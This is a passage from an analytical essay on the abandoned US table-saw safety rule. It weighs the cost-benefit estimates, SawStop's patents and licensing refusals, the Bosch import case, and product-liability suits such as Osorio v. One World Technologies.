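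Excluding pain and suffering altogether would go too far, but doing so shows how much the result depends on them. Adler said the 2017 proposal would be worthwhile even without them. On the 2023 figures, the remaining benefits would still exceed the costs for all saws together, though only barely at the high cost estimate, but not for bench saws alone. The benefit estimate for bench saws is also a little high, because it uses the overall 31% share for medical costs and lost work, and that share is lower for less severe injuries.

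If the guard also worked as well as the 2017 study suggested, AIM would save about $265 per bench saw in medical costs and lost work, which is less than even the low estimate of its cost.

The estimates of medical costs and lost work, which average about $25,000 per injury, look reasonable. *Mind your hand during the energy crunch*, a medical study of circular-saw injuries, cites an earlier estimate of $22,086 for treatment and $8,668 in lost wages.

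The Commission may also have underestimated the harm. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Comments on CPSC Table Saw Special Study* (2019) drew on a physician's analysis to argue that hospital records understate the severity of some saw injuries. Lacerations made up 58.1% of the treated injuries, and the label covers both a cut that needs a few stitches and one that severs a tendon. The cost model relies on the diagnosis and the body part, so it may assign some serious injuries the cost of an ordinary cut.

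### Why don't buyers pay for it already?

Miller and Yarborough's broadest argument was that buyers would have paid thousands of dollars for AIM if it were worth that much to them. SawStop saws had been on sale for more than a decade, and most people bought something cheaper. *Statement of Commissioner Joseph P. Mohorovic* made a similar case against the 2017 proposal, saying that consumers had made a choice and that the risk was reasonable.

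The argument has some force. Table-saw buyers know the blade is dangerous, and a government estimate that contradicts what millions of them do needs a good explanation.

There are two fairly good reasons why buyers might turn down AIM even if its benefits exceed its cost. First, they have never been offered it at anything close to its estimated cost. When the Institute compared prices, SawStop's cheapest saw was $899, while similar saws without the system were $150 to $400. Declining to pay an extra $500 or more doesn't show that someone would decline to pay $193. Second, buyers don't bear the whole cost of an injury. Health insurers pay many of the bills, employers lose some of the work, and on a building site the person who chose the saw may not be the person using it. Miller and Yarborough said that there was no such cost to others, which overlooks these examples.

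People may also underestimate their own risk because they think of themselves as careful, though the Commission did not measure this. Revealed preference is a good reason to doubt the full price put on pain and suffering, but not to put the benefit at zero.

### Users who take more risks or switch tools

The Power Tool Institute reported that, according to SawStop's own data, operators were nearly five times as likely to touch the blade of a SawStop as the blade of an ordinary saw. It blamed a false sense of security that leads people to leave the guard off. Another possible explanation is that SawStop hears about minor touches that wouldn't lead to a hospital visit on any saw.

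Even if the figure is right, five times as many contacts would leave only half of the original harm, provided AIM removes 90% of the harm from each contact. AIM would be 50% effective overall, and the rule would still have a net benefit of $440 million a year at the high cost estimate. This calculation leaves out the additional injuries the Institute expected from kickback and from particles flying into people's eyes.

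Some people would respond to higher prices by using other tools. The Institute gave the dangerous example of holding a portable circular saw upside down to use it as a table saw. Miller and Yarborough expected people to keep old saws for longer. The Commission accepted that both responses could reduce the rule's benefits, but it did not estimate by how much.

The Commission implicitly assumed that people who go without a new saw would get hurt as often as if they had bought one. It counted injury savings only on the saws that people would still buy. It counted no injuries avoided by people who gave up sawing and no extra injuries among those who switched to something more dangerous.

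If AIM is expensive, about 297,000 fewer people a year would buy a bench saw. Their injury costs would have to average about $1,440 more than on an ordinary saw, a 41% increase, to cancel the $427 million net benefit on bench saws. If AIM is cheap, far fewer people would be deterred, and their injury costs would have to more than quadruple. A 41% increase is possible if many people improvise with circular saws, but less likely if most borrow a saw, keep an old one or hire a carpenter.

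### How much would AIM really cost?

The answer depends more on AIM's cost than on most of the disputes about injuries. In 2012, SawStop estimated that the extra parts would cost about $58 per saw, and another firm estimated $74. The Power Tool Institute said that redesign and retooling would cost each manufacturer between $2 million and $10 million. The Institute's five members that make table saws sell about 80% of those bought in America. Even if each spent $10 million and spread it over five years of bench saw sales alone, at the Commission's lowest sales estimate, redesign and retooling would add less than $60 per saw.

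Stronger frames would add to that, especially on the lightest saws. Still, it is hard to see how these figures would add up to $651, and the Commission expected costs to fall after about five years. Excluding any royalties, the true cost is probably closer to the low estimate.

The Institute disagrees. It expects the price of bench saws to rise by $900 to $1,000, based mainly on what SawStop charges. Those prices are poor evidence of manufacturing cost, because SawStop sells well-built saws and has little competition. Even a $1,000 increase would be less than a third of the $3,153 that AIM is supposed to save.

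The Institute also objected to the cost of replacement parts, and in 2017 it suggested a figure of $36 a year. The Commission replied in 2023 that this could make the net benefit negative, as low as −$270.24 per bench saw. The Commission's own tables don't support that result. Raising the annual cost from $14 to $36 adds about $190 over ten years, which leaves a net benefit of roughly $1,750 even at the high cost.

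The Institute now says in its fact sheet that the brake goes off more than once a year, counting false alarms. At its prices of $155 to $210 for a blade and cartridge, replacements would cost more than $155 a year, far above the $36 it gave the Commission. The nine-year figure is more believable because owners must buy a new cartridge before they can use the brake again. Miller and Yarborough said the lightest saws would at least double in weight and become slower to move around a building site, a cost that nobody has priced.

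The Institute cited an outside review that concluded the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by $388.3 million a year. The review found that the Commission's estimate of injury costs should be at least 50% lower and that the Commission had understated the costs of the rule by 60% to 80%. The fact sheet doesn't name the reviewer or show the calculation. Halving the injury costs and adding 80% to the Commission's high-end estimate of the rule's costs still leaves a net benefit of about $35 million, so the review must have used larger adjustments or changed something else.

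John Graham, who had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gave a more troubling figure in an expert report for the injured man in *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies, Inc. et al*. He calculated that the benefits of AIM would justify adding at most $753 to the cost of a typical saw. The National Consumers League's *NCL Fact Sheet on Saw Safety* compared this with a cost of about $100 and concluded that a rule was clearly worthwhile. Graham and Chang (2015) later published a similar analysis in *Reducing the Risk of Injury from Table Saw Use*, starting from about 28,000 emergency visits and 2,000 finger amputations a year.

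Graham's estimate of $753 in benefits per saw is less than a quarter of the Commission's figure for a bench saw, and inflation can't explain so large a difference. Graham was an expert for an injured plaintiff and had little reason to underestimate the benefit. The $753 is comfortably above the Commission's low estimate of AIM's cost but below its high one, so by Graham's figure the rule is a good idea only if AIM is cheap.

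### Royalties and who pays them

The Commission's cost estimate excluded any royalties that other manufacturers might have had to pay SawStop's owner to use its patents. A royalty is a transfer, which makes one party poorer and another richer by the same amount. Leaving transfers out is standard practice when the question is whether society as a whole gains.

But royalties raise prices, so they would drive away more buyers than the Commission allowed for. SawStop's parent company is also German, so an analysis that counted only gains and losses to Americans would treat money sent to it as a loss.

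Miller and Yarborough cited the Commission's 2017 estimate that royalties would total $30 million to $35 million a year, assuming a rate of 8%. Counting all of that as a cost would only slightly reduce a net benefit of $1.11 billion. But the rate could have been higher, because nothing in the rule would have held it to 8%.

The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which speaks for small businesses within the federal government, objected instead that the Commission's analysis of small firms did not estimate the royalties they would pay. Seven of the 23 firms selling table saws in the United States were small, and most would have to license AIM because they couldn't afford to develop it. Royalties are a real cost to these firms, whoever receives them. The Commission gave no estimate in that analysis even though its staff had mentioned a royalty of 8% of the wholesale price elsewhere in the same package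 of documents. The Office was right that small firms could not comment usefully on the cost without an estimate.

### The alternatives

The Commission considered five alternatives: doing nothing, allowing more time to comply, exempting contractor and cabinet saws, requiring AIM on only some of each firm's models, and running an information campaign. It described the likely effects of each but did not calculate their costs and benefits, an omission the Office of Advocacy complained about.

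By the Commission's figures, exempting contractor and cabinet saws from the rule would keep the bench saws' net benefit of $427 million to $1.18 billion. It would give up $690 million to $890 million a year, including all the benefits from cabinet saws, which cost the least to protect relative to the injuries they cause.

The Office of Advocacy wanted the Commission to consider the opposite, exempting portable saws. Small firms had told the office that most accidents happen on larger saws in professional workshops. The Power Tool Institute made a similar argument using the Commission's survey from 2007 and 2008, in which bench saws accounted for 10.5% of injuries and cabinet saws for 68.7%. In the 2017 study, the shares were 60.9% for bench saws and 9.1% for cabinet saws.

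If the old split were right, AIM would prevent only about $540 of injury cost per bench saw, less than half of the high-end cost. But the Commission had good reason to discard that survey, because its answers were contradictory. The Institute's alternative evidence is much worse. Its members had heard of 25 blade-contact injuries on their bench saws in six years, and the Institute used that count to calculate that all the bench saws in America had caused 74. Injured people have no duty to tell the manufacturer, and most presumably only go to a doctor.

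Exempting bench saws would keep between 43% and 62% of the rule's net benefit for about a third of its cost. People who can afford only a $150 saw could still buy one. This makes the exemption look like the most attractive alternative, but more than half of the remaining benefit would depend on the unexplained cost of cabinet-saw injuries. The exemption would also do little for the small manufacturers the Office was representing, because most of them make contractor and cabinet saws.

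## Would the table-saw rule have given one company a monopoly?

SawStop would probably not have become the only firm selling table saws in America. But the rule could have given it a great deal of power over what its rivals paid to stay in business, and nothing in the proposal limited that power.

The case against the rule starts with SawStop's conduct. Its founder, Stephen Gass, asked the government to require a technology he had patented. By 2016 he had filed more than 140 patent applications and held more than 100 patents on it, according to CPSC staff quoted by Feldman (2023). SawStop had sought royalties of 8% of a saw's wholesale price. Once it was selling its own saws, it turned away firms that asked for a licence. When Bosch brought out a rival saw, SawStop got the government to block its import. Under a mandate, every other manufacturer would have had to use this kind of technology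 or stop selling table saws.

### The licences SawStop refused

Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, quotes letters between SawStop and Grizzly, a seller of woodworking machines. In July 2011 Gass told Grizzly that SawStop now had a business to protect, and that if Grizzly was serious about a licence, it should encourage the CPSC to adopt a new standard. That September he said that SawStop would earn less from royalties on Grizzly's saws than from selling the same number of saws itself. He said a mandate would change this, and that SawStop would then offer "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers". When Grizzly asked again in August 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

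Grizzly chose which letters to publish, so they may leave out relevant facts. But Stanley Black & Decker, which also makes saws, told the CPSC that SawStop had refused licences to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 because SawStop feared losing sales.

Gass's promise of non-discriminatory licences gave rivals limited protection, because a royalty can be the same for everyone and still be very high. SawStop would only be paying itself. A high royalty would also raise its rivals' prices and send some of their customers to SawStop, so the company could gain whether its rivals paid or left the market.

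Stanley also objected to a royalty based on the price of the whole saw. At 8%, the royalty is $24 on a saw that wholesales for $300 and $160 on one that wholesales for $2,000, even though the brake is much the same. Stanley had a point, because SawStop didn't invent the motor or the table. But the cost of the extra parts is a poor basis too, since most of the value lies in the idea rather than the aluminium. Those parts cost $58 to $74, so charging 8% of that would bring in only about $5 or $6. A flat fee per saw would be fairer than either.

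SawStop argued in the Bosch case that its patents had no established royalty rate, because it had tried to license them to the industry and nobody had taken a licence.

### How a performance standard can have one lawful supplier

The CPSC's proposal set a maximum depth of cut and left the method to the manufacturer. Patents would still have limited which effective methods a firm could legally sell. If one company's patents cover every practical method, that company has the same control as if the rule had required its device.

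The Bosch case shows how this can happen. *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2019) collects the orders and opinion. SawStop complained in 2015 that Bosch's saw infringed six of its patents, and later dropped two of them. The judge found that Bosch had infringed two of the remaining four but not the other two, and that it had failed to show that any of the patents were invalid. Bosch's saw dropped its blade instead of braking it, but it still infringed because the two patents dealt with combining a system that detects contact with a person and a system that then disables the blade. Infringing a single valid patent is enough to keep a saw off the market.

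The International Trade Commission (ITC) could have allowed imports of Bosch's saw if excluding it would harm public health, competition or consumers. It decided that SawStop's portable saw, at $1,299, was a reasonable substitute for Bosch's, at $1,499, and that SawStop could make enough of them. Saws with AIM were less than 1% of the market, so losing one would hardly affect competition in table saws as a whole.

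The Power Tool Institute pointed out that this last argument would fail if the CPSC required AIM on every saw. The ITC declined to speculate about that. About three months later the CPSC, which had no authority to license patents, proposed such a requirement. Each agency acted reasonably given its legal duties, but neither addressed the combined effect of the import ban and a mandate.

A mandate also makes a licence worth more. Suppose a manufacturer makes $60 of profit on each ordinary saw, and AIM would attract enough buyers to raise this to $70. Without a mandate, the manufacturer would pay at most $10 per saw for a licence. Under a mandate, it can no longer sell the ordinary saw, so it might pay nearly $70 to stay in the market. Economists call this hold-up, because the extra $60 comes from the bargaining power the rule creates and not from a better invention.

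If another company offered an equally good system for $15 per saw, SawStop couldn't charge much more than that, however many patents it had. So whether the rule would have created a monopoly depends mainly on whether manufacturers could lawfully use a second system at an affordable price.

### The objection inside government

In his dissent from the 2023 proposal, attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Peter Feldman complained that the agency did not know the status of most of SawStop's patents, who else might hold relevant ones, or on what terms the owners would license them, if at all. Feldman had voted to publish other proposals despite doubts, because public comments can fill gaps, but he thought this one had too many gaps for comments to fill.

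On the same day, Feldman wrote to Gass and to the head of the American arm of TTS, the German group that bought SawStop in 2017. He asked for a list of patents, their licensing history, and a promise either to make the essential ones free or to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. He also quoted a 2019 email in which TTS's American chief executive told CPSC staff that the firm would not work out a licence structure while doing so still looked like "a futile exercise". Feldman took this as a sign that TTS would exploit a monopoly. It may only mean that TTS saw no point in setting prices for a rule that the CPSC might never adopt, but the CPSC needed those prices to decide whether to adopt it.

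Earlier in the month of the vote, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, issued its *Guidance on Accounting for Competition Effects When Developing and Analyzing Regulatory Actions*. Feldman and Commissioner Richard Trumka, who supported the proposal, questioned staff about the guidance at the meeting. The minutes in CPSC list the topic but not the staff's answers.

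The CPSC's analysis of competition effects had an obvious gap. Its economists expected some firms, especially small ones, to leave the market, and they expected prices to rise further if many did. They left this increase out of their estimate because they couldn't tell how many firms would go. They could have given a low and a high figure, as they did for the cost of making the saws, which they were just as unsure about.

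The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opposed the rule in a September 2025 letter to the White House budget office (Ferguson, 2025). He was responding to an executive order that told him to identify regulations that harm competition. He recommended deleting or changing more than 125 regulations and cited the table saw proposal as one of a handful of examples. He wrote that "the sole patent holder of the finger detection technology" had proposed the regulation and was using it to eliminate competition. A footnote says the letter gives Ferguson's own views, not the FTC's, though the FTC repeated the claim about a sole patent holder in a press release.

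The evidence for that claim is weak. The letter says recent public reporting "revealed" SawStop's role, but it cites an opinion column in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Gass's petition had been public for 22 years. "Sole patent holder" also looks wrong. The Consumer Product Safety Commission knew of three firms that had sold saws with AIM, and Feldman, who opposed the rule, had written to one of them, Felder, as a holder of relevant patents. It would have been fairer to say that SawStop had by far the largest known collection of patents and had shown that it would enforce them.

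The CPSC had announced that it was dropping the rule four weeks before Ferguson sent his letter, so the letter didn't cause that decision. Carrier Management (2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties had already objected in 2024 to a rule based on technology that one manufacturer owned. The CPSC's announcement, *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), covered several unrelated proposals and did not analyze the patents. It said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors", which fits the table-saw rule better than the others because SawStop's owner is German.

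### Could rivals have complied?

The CPSC replied that the market was more open than critics claimed and would open further once a rule was in place. Its several pieces of evidence varied widely in quality.

The proposal allowed any test method that accurately showed whether a saw complied. A saw that detects hands with a camera might not react to a bar of conductive rubber, so a compulsory electrical test could have kept out a good design. But allowing other tests doesn't address patents, and it helps only if somebody has another detection method. In 2017, Miller and Yarborough pointed out that all the existing systems detected contact electrically and that only SawStop and Bosch could meet the standard.

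Felder changed that after the 2017 proposal with a system that senses a hand before it reaches the blade, and the CPSC expected a mandate to encourage more such inventions. That seems likely, since a mandate would create hundreds of thousands of sales a year for anyone with a cheaper system. However, Felder had put its system only on a very expensive sliding saw, and nobody had shown that it could work on a $400 portable one.

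According to Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, SawStop sued Felder for patent infringement in May 2024. Felder may have had a good defence, but small manufacturers thinking of licensing its system would have had to consider whether SawStop would sue them too.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission found that only two of SawStop's more than 100 patents had expired since 2017. But American patents generally last 20 years from filing, and Gass's invention dates from 1999, so the earliest patents were reaching the end of their terms. The monopoly objection was therefore weaker in 2023 than in 2003, and it would have been weaker still by the time a rule took effect. In Stuart's account, however, Stanley Black & Decker argued that SawStop still held patents that could block competitors for nearly another decade.

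The CPSC also proposed to give manufacturers 36 months to comply. It said this was because the market was "dominated by a single supplier" and it wanted to leave time for new inventions and licence negotiations. But it estimated that redesigning a saw and retooling the factory takes one to three years. A firm that spent the first year negotiating with SawStop might just have made the deadline, but a firm that spent two years inventing its own system probably would not have.

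Trumka wanted the deadline much sooner, perhaps 30 days after the final rule, because he believed the big manufacturers might already have what they needed. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic had worked together on AIM in a joint venture through the Power Tool Institute. CPSC staff said the venture had led to at least one commercially viable product. Trumka wrote to the companies to ask who owned the rights, and suggested all the institute's members might be able to use the results.

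This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bosch is the only one of the four known to have sold a saw with AIM, so the viable product was presumably the saw that the ITC had barred. A patent lets its owner stop others from selling an invention, but it doesn't give the owner the right to sell it, because the invention may still infringe someone else's patent. The joint venture's members may therefore have been free to use each other's work but unable to sell it without SawStop's permission.

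But Bosch seems to have obtained that permission. In December 2018, SawStop told the ITC that it had reached a licence agreement with Bosch, and asked the ITC to change its orders to reflect this. The ITC's *Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding* (2019) explains that no change was necessary, since the orders had always allowed licensed saws. If the licence covered Bosch's saw, the import ban stopped being an obstacle almost five years before the CPSC's 2023 proposal.

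Neither side made much of this, perhaps because Bosch had not come back. It told the CPSC in 2020 that it had no current plans to sell the saw in America again. The terms of the settlement, which are secret, may have been unattractive, or Bosch may have decided that few people would pay $1,499 for a portable saw when ordinary ones cost a fraction of that. A mandate would have removed the second reason, so Bosch was probably the most likely second supplier, though its costs would still have depended partly on what it had agreed with SawStop.

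### Was one patent the real obstacle?

In February 2024, while the CPSC was considering comments on its proposal, SawStop promised to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day a rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). The company's chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had identified this patent as "their key obstacle to offering safer saws".

At a CPSC hearing, Howard was asked about the company's many other patents. According to Feldman and Dziak, he said he knew of none that would stop other firms from developing this kind of technology. "We are not a gatekeeper," he told the commissioners. Given another chance to commit to licensing the rest, he called the topic moot. The lawsuit against Felder came less than three months later and involved three of those patents.

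The 840 patent may well have been the biggest obstacle, but it was not among the two patents that stopped Bosch or the three in the Felder suit. Some of those patents may have expired before a rule took effect, and others may cover details that a competent engineer could avoid, as Bosch did with two of them. The pledge was a real concession and would probably have made a mandate less dangerous for competitors.

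SawStop could have promised not to enforce its other patents against saws built to meet the rule. If those patents wouldn't obstruct anyone, as SawStop said, it would have lost nothing by making that promise. It didn't make one, and then sued over three of the patents.

The timing of the pledge was awkward too, because SawStop would have given up the patent on the same day that manufacturers had to stop making ordinary saws. Manufacturers would have needed to design, build and test new models before then, while the patent was still in force. They could have done much of this in Taiwan or China, where most table saws are made and an American patent doesn't apply. Any work in the United States would have carried a legal risk unless SawStop agreed not to enforce the patent.

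### Did the other manufacturers bring this on themselves?

SawStop's defenders can fairly say that the established manufacturers had a chance to adopt the technology. Gass tried to license it to them before SawStop sold any saws. If two or three large firms had agreed, AIM would have had several suppliers long before the CPSC proposed anything. The National Consumers League's *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards* similarly complains that most manufacturers have kept resisting a mandate even though the technology has been available for years.

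In 2014 SawStop brought an antitrust suit, *SD3 v. Black & Decker*, named after its parent company at the time. It alleged that manufacturers had conspired in the early 2000s to refuse licences. A firm can turn down a licence on its own for almost any reason, but competitors who agree to turn it down together may be breaking the law. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers feared lawsuits, because if one firm sold a safer saw, people injured by the other firms' saws would have a stronger case.

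The trial court dismissed the case that year because it thought the complaint contained too little to suggest an agreement. In 2015 a federal appeals court revived the claim of a joint refusal against some of the manufacturers, but not the separate claims that they had manipulated the voluntary safety standards for saws. The revived claim then failed because the time limit was four years and SawStop had sued more than a decade after the alleged agreement. SawStop argued that the manufacturers had hidden what they did, but in 2018 the appeals court ruled that it had had reason to be suspicious much earlier and had not investigated properly.

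So no court decided whether the manufacturers conspired. In its 2015 ruling, the court assumed SawStop's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and decided only whether they were detailed enough for the case to proceed. The 2018 ruling was about whether SawStop had sued in time. It is therefore wrong to cite either ruling as proof that a boycott did or didn't happen.

Even a proven boycott would explain only part of what happened. If Stanley's account is right, the large manufacturers were asking for licences by 2009 and SawStop was refusing. Whatever happened in 2001 or 2002, those refusals were SawStop's own choice, and they made sense for a company that wanted to sell more saws. The history affects how much sympathy the manufacturers deserve, but it has much less bearing on what a mandate would have done to prices or to small firms that had no part in the dispute.

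### What the government could have settled first

The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not order SawStop to share its patents. When commenters asked the agency for an open licence, it replied that its governing statute gave it no authority to license patents or control the cost of products.

The CPSC did have bargaining power, because SawStop wanted the rule. Under the statute, the agency also had to consider how to achieve its aim with the least damage to competition. It could have announced that it was unlikely to issue a final rule until SawStop and TTS had signed a binding commitment on licence terms. A court might have questioned a rule that depended on a private promise, but the CPSC never tried this approach.

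Stanley Black & Decker proposed such a commitment in its comments, which Stuart quotes. SawStop and TTS would promise FRAND terms on any patent that proved essential for AIM, and would give up the right to seek a ban on the products of any manufacturer willing to pay a fair rate. The CPSC wouldn't have had to work out which of more than 100 patents were essential. Stanley had an interest in a low rate because it would have been one of the firms paying, but the proposal is still a good one.

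The promise's weak point is the word "reasonable", which lawyers could have argued over for years. A maximum fee per saw, published before the final vote, would have been better. Small firms could then have worked out whether they could afford to stay in the market, and the CPSC could have included the fee in its estimates. The promise would also have needed to take effect when the rule was published and to bind anyone who later bought the patents.

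The CPSC could also have waited for competition, starting the 36 months only when a second, independent company could lawfully supply AIM at a price that makers of cheap saws could pay. This would have dealt with the monopoly objection directly, but the manufacturers best placed to develop a second system didn't want the rule, and they could have put it off indefinitely by developing nothing. On the corrected figures, each year of delay would also have given up net benefits of $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. A final deadline would have limited the delay.

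The Minnesota bill of 2026 exempts any firm that can't get a necessary patent licence on fair terms. This weakens SawStop's bargaining position, because if it asks for too much, its rival can keep selling ordinary saws without paying it a fee. But a manufacturer that would rather not comply has an incentive to call a fair offer unfair, so somebody neutral would have to judge the terms.

Binding licensing terms look like the best of these options because they wouldn't have delayed the rule by much. Gass told Grizzly in 2011 that SawStop would license everyone on equal terms if a mandate came. If the company still meant it, it would have given up little by signing a commitment to do so with a reasonable cap on the fee.

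## Can lawsuits after an injury do the work of a mandate?

Lawsuits did not make flesh detection standard on table saws. By the end of 2014, injured people had filed more than 200 suits against manufacturers over saws that lacked it, and one jury had awarded $1.5 million. A year later, SawStop was still the only company selling a saw with flesh detection. Suits over chatbots seem to have changed products faster, probably because changing software costs much less than redesigning a saw.

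### A $179 saw and a $1.5 million verdict

Carlos Osorio worked for a contractor who installed and repaired hardwood floors. In April 2005 he was cutting a board lengthwise on a small Ryobi saw, which his employer had bought at Home Depot for $179, when his left hand slipped into the blade. He was working without the blade guard or the rip fence, a rail that keeps the board straight.

Osorio sued Ryobi, arguing that the saw was defective because it had no flesh detection. Judge Torruella (2011) described the evidence in Ryobi's appeal, *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*. Stephen Gass, SawStop's founder, testified that he had shown Ryobi his invention in 2000 and that it would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw. Ryobi replied that the brake would make a small saw bigger, heavier and more expensive, that wet wood could set it off, and that a light frame might not absorb the shock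 of stopping the blade.

Nobody had a Ryobi saw with a brake to show the jury. According to Fine Woodworking's *Defense Outgunned in Osorio Table Saw Lawsuit* (2010), the defence relied on tests in which the brake eventually destroyed a sturdier Bosch saw, and argued that a Ryobi would fare worse. Osorio's lawyer then showed the jury the same Bosch model, which was 30 pounds heavier than the Ryobi but still portable and fairly cheap, and had done well when first tested with the brake.

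The jury found for Osorio after eight days but put 35% of the blame on him. He still received the full $1.5 million because the jury also found that Ryobi had breached its implied warranty, a promise implied by law that the product is fit for ordinary use. His carelessness did not reduce the award on that claim.

JLC's *Table-Saw Lawsuit Rattles Power-Tool Industry* reports that the insurer of Osorio's employer started the lawsuit to recover what it had already paid for the accident, and that the insurer would be repaid first from any money the suit won. Gass used the case to argue that people who buy ordinary saws already pay for other people's injuries.

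Massachusetts juries weigh five factors in judging a design:

- how serious the danger is
- how likely it is
- whether a safer design is mechanically feasible
- what the safer design would cost
- what disadvantages it would have for the product and the buyer.

Ryobi argued that Osorio had to prove his case on each of these factors, including weight and cost. The appeals court disagreed, ruling that the jury could balance the factors as it saw fit and that Osorio did not have to prove that the brake's benefits exceeded its costs. This test is much looser than the one the Consumer Product Safety Commission faced, and it lets a jury decide without knowing how many people such saws injure.

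States disagree about whether an injured person must offer a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that they say the manufacturer should have used. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that it was only one factor among several. Torruella suggested that a Massachusetts plaintiff might win without one, citing an old case about a snowmobile. But in February 2026, in a case about an industrial laser cutter, the same appeals court said that Massachusetts plaintiffs must show an available change that would reduce the risk without undue cost (*Alicea v. Cincinnati Incorporated*; Aframe, 2026).

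### Did the verdict condemn every cheap saw?

Ryobi argued that Osorio was challenging a whole class of products. If a light, inexpensive saw is defective because it lacks a brake that would make it heavier and more expensive, Ryobi reasoned, then every light, inexpensive saw is defective. Lawyers call this categorical liability, and courts have generally refused to impose it. The same appeals court had once rejected a claim that cigarettes were defective simply because their risks outweighed their usefulness.

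Ryobi also cited cases in which a safer design existed but would have changed what the buyer was getting. A Volkswagen microbus protected people less well in a crash than an ordinary car, but it was cheap and could carry more. A bullet-resistant vest covered less of the body than other models, but it was cooler and easier to move in. In both cases the courts let the manufacturer sell the less protective product.

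The court rejected the comparison because categorical liability means holding a manufacturer liable when no reasonable alternative exists. Osorio had proposed an alternative, both sides had argued about it for hours, and the jury had believed him.

That answer is legally sound, but it does not fully address Ryobi's point. If the brake is a reasonable alternative for this saw, it is probably a reasonable alternative for almost every other bench saw. A manufacturer that treated the verdict as a rule would have had to stop selling $179 saws. The verdict differed from a ban in that the next jury was free to disagree.

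Whether a safety feature turns a saw into a different product is a question of degree. Adding a $150 brake to a $179 saw raises its price by 84%, and some buyers would see the result as a different product. The Verdict (2014) reported a defence lawyer's comparison with an $18,000 car that a jury calls defective because it lacks a $15,000 safety feature. The comparison leaves out how much harm the feature prevents. On the Consumer Product Safety Commission's figures, a brake would prevent about $3,153 of harm over the life of a bench saw, so it would be a bargain at $150.

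### Other juries disagreed

Brandon Stollings lost an index finger and parts of other fingers in May 2007, when a Ryobi table saw kicked back and pulled his hand into the blade. He said the saw should have had either a brake or a riving knife. Ryobi replied that he had caused the accident, complaining that he had not read the manual, used the guard or used the gauge that steadies a board during a crosscut, according to *Ryobi Wins Table Saw Safety Litigation* in Woodworker's Journal. The trial judge noted in *Stollings v. Ryobi Technologies, Inc. et al* that Stollings had never taken the guard out of its packaging. In 2012 a Chicago jury unanimously found for Ryobi.

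A federal appeals court threw out that verdict in 2013. Judge Hamilton wrote that Ryobi had spent more than half of its opening statement claiming that Stollings's lawyers were in a joint venture with Gass to force manufacturers to buy licences. The lawyers had filed more than 90 saw cases, and Gass was an unpaid expert witness in them. Ryobi could tell the jury that Gass stood to gain, but could not attack the lawyers' motives, which had nothing to do with whether the saw was defective. Its only evidence of the joint venture was a newspaper article that the trial judge should have excluded.

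The reversal didn't establish that the saw was defective. Hamilton thought both sides had strong evidence. Stollings had ignored the guard, but Ryobi's former chief engineer had taken the same kind of guard off his saw at home and fitted a riving knife.

Jaroslaw Wielgus was injured by another Ryobi saw in 2006, and his case shows how hard it is to answer a regulator's question in a trial. In *Wielgus v. Ryobi Technologies, Inc. et al* (Kim, 2012), a magistrate judge decided before trial what the jury could hear. Gass could testify that the brake would have worked on the saw, though he had not tested it on that model and his own portable prototype was about 40 pounds heavier. He could also give his estimate of the extra cost, $100 to $150. But he could not tell the jury how much buyers of cheap saws would pay for the brake unless he first showed the judge a proper basis for that opinion.

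Kim excluded John Graham's estimate that a brake was worth up to $753 a saw. Kim objected partly to Graham's assumption that the brake would be 90% effective, which he had based on Gass's statement that it worked in the "vast majority" of cases. Kim also thought the estimate might help someone decide whether to require brakes on all saws, but the jury had to decide whether one model was defective. Kim barred the government's estimate that saw injuries cost $2.13 billion a year as well, because the jury might punish Ryobi for injuries to other people.

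The judge in Stollings's case excluded Graham's testimony for similar reasons. Graham tried to support the 90% figure by estimating how often the brake would fail: 5% of blade injuries would happen with the saw off or slowing down, 3% with the brake bypassed, and 2% because the hand was moving too fast. The judge rejected these estimates because they came too late. It also looks as if Graham worked backwards, since they add up to exactly the 10% he needed. Still, listing the ways a safeguard can fail is the right way to estimate its effectiveness, and the appeals court decided that the jury should have heard from him.

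The appeals court had the better view on relevance. A manufacturer chooses a design before it knows who will be hurt, so it should consider the average harm per saw. Kim was right, though, that an average across all saws can mislead. By the Commission's later figures, the cost of injuries on a cabinet saw is several times that on a bench saw, so Graham should have calculated a figure for saws like the one that injured Wielgus.

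The later verdicts were split too. In December 2014 a Minnesota jury rejected a $6.4 million claim from a man whose saw had severed a nerve, according to Johnson & Bell (2014), the law firm that defended the manufacturers. In May 2015 a Florida jury found for William Anderson, who had lost three fingers while cutting Formica. *Ryobi Settles Table Saw Injury Suit For $2M* (Packel, 2017) reported in May 2017 that Ryobi had settled with a Philadelphia man who had lost part of one finger and damaged the nerves in another.

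Anderson and Osorio had both worked without a guard, but Osorio's award was 56 times as large. Judge Byron (2015), in *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc. et al*, entered judgment for $26,949. The jury had blamed Anderson for 75% of his injury, and he had won on a claim where his share of the blame reduced the award. The jury must have valued the whole injury at about $108,000.

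When courts reduce an award because the victim was careless, they give users a reason to be careful but weaken the manufacturer's reason to install a device, such as a brake, that protects careless users. If users are 75% to blame for the typical accident, the manufacturer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, even though the brake would have prevented nearly all of it.

### Why adopting the brake could make a company easier to sue

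Osorio alleged that manufacturers had a collective understanding not to adopt Gass's invention, because one company's safer saw would help people injured by the others' saws win in court. SawStop later gave the same reason in its antitrust suit.

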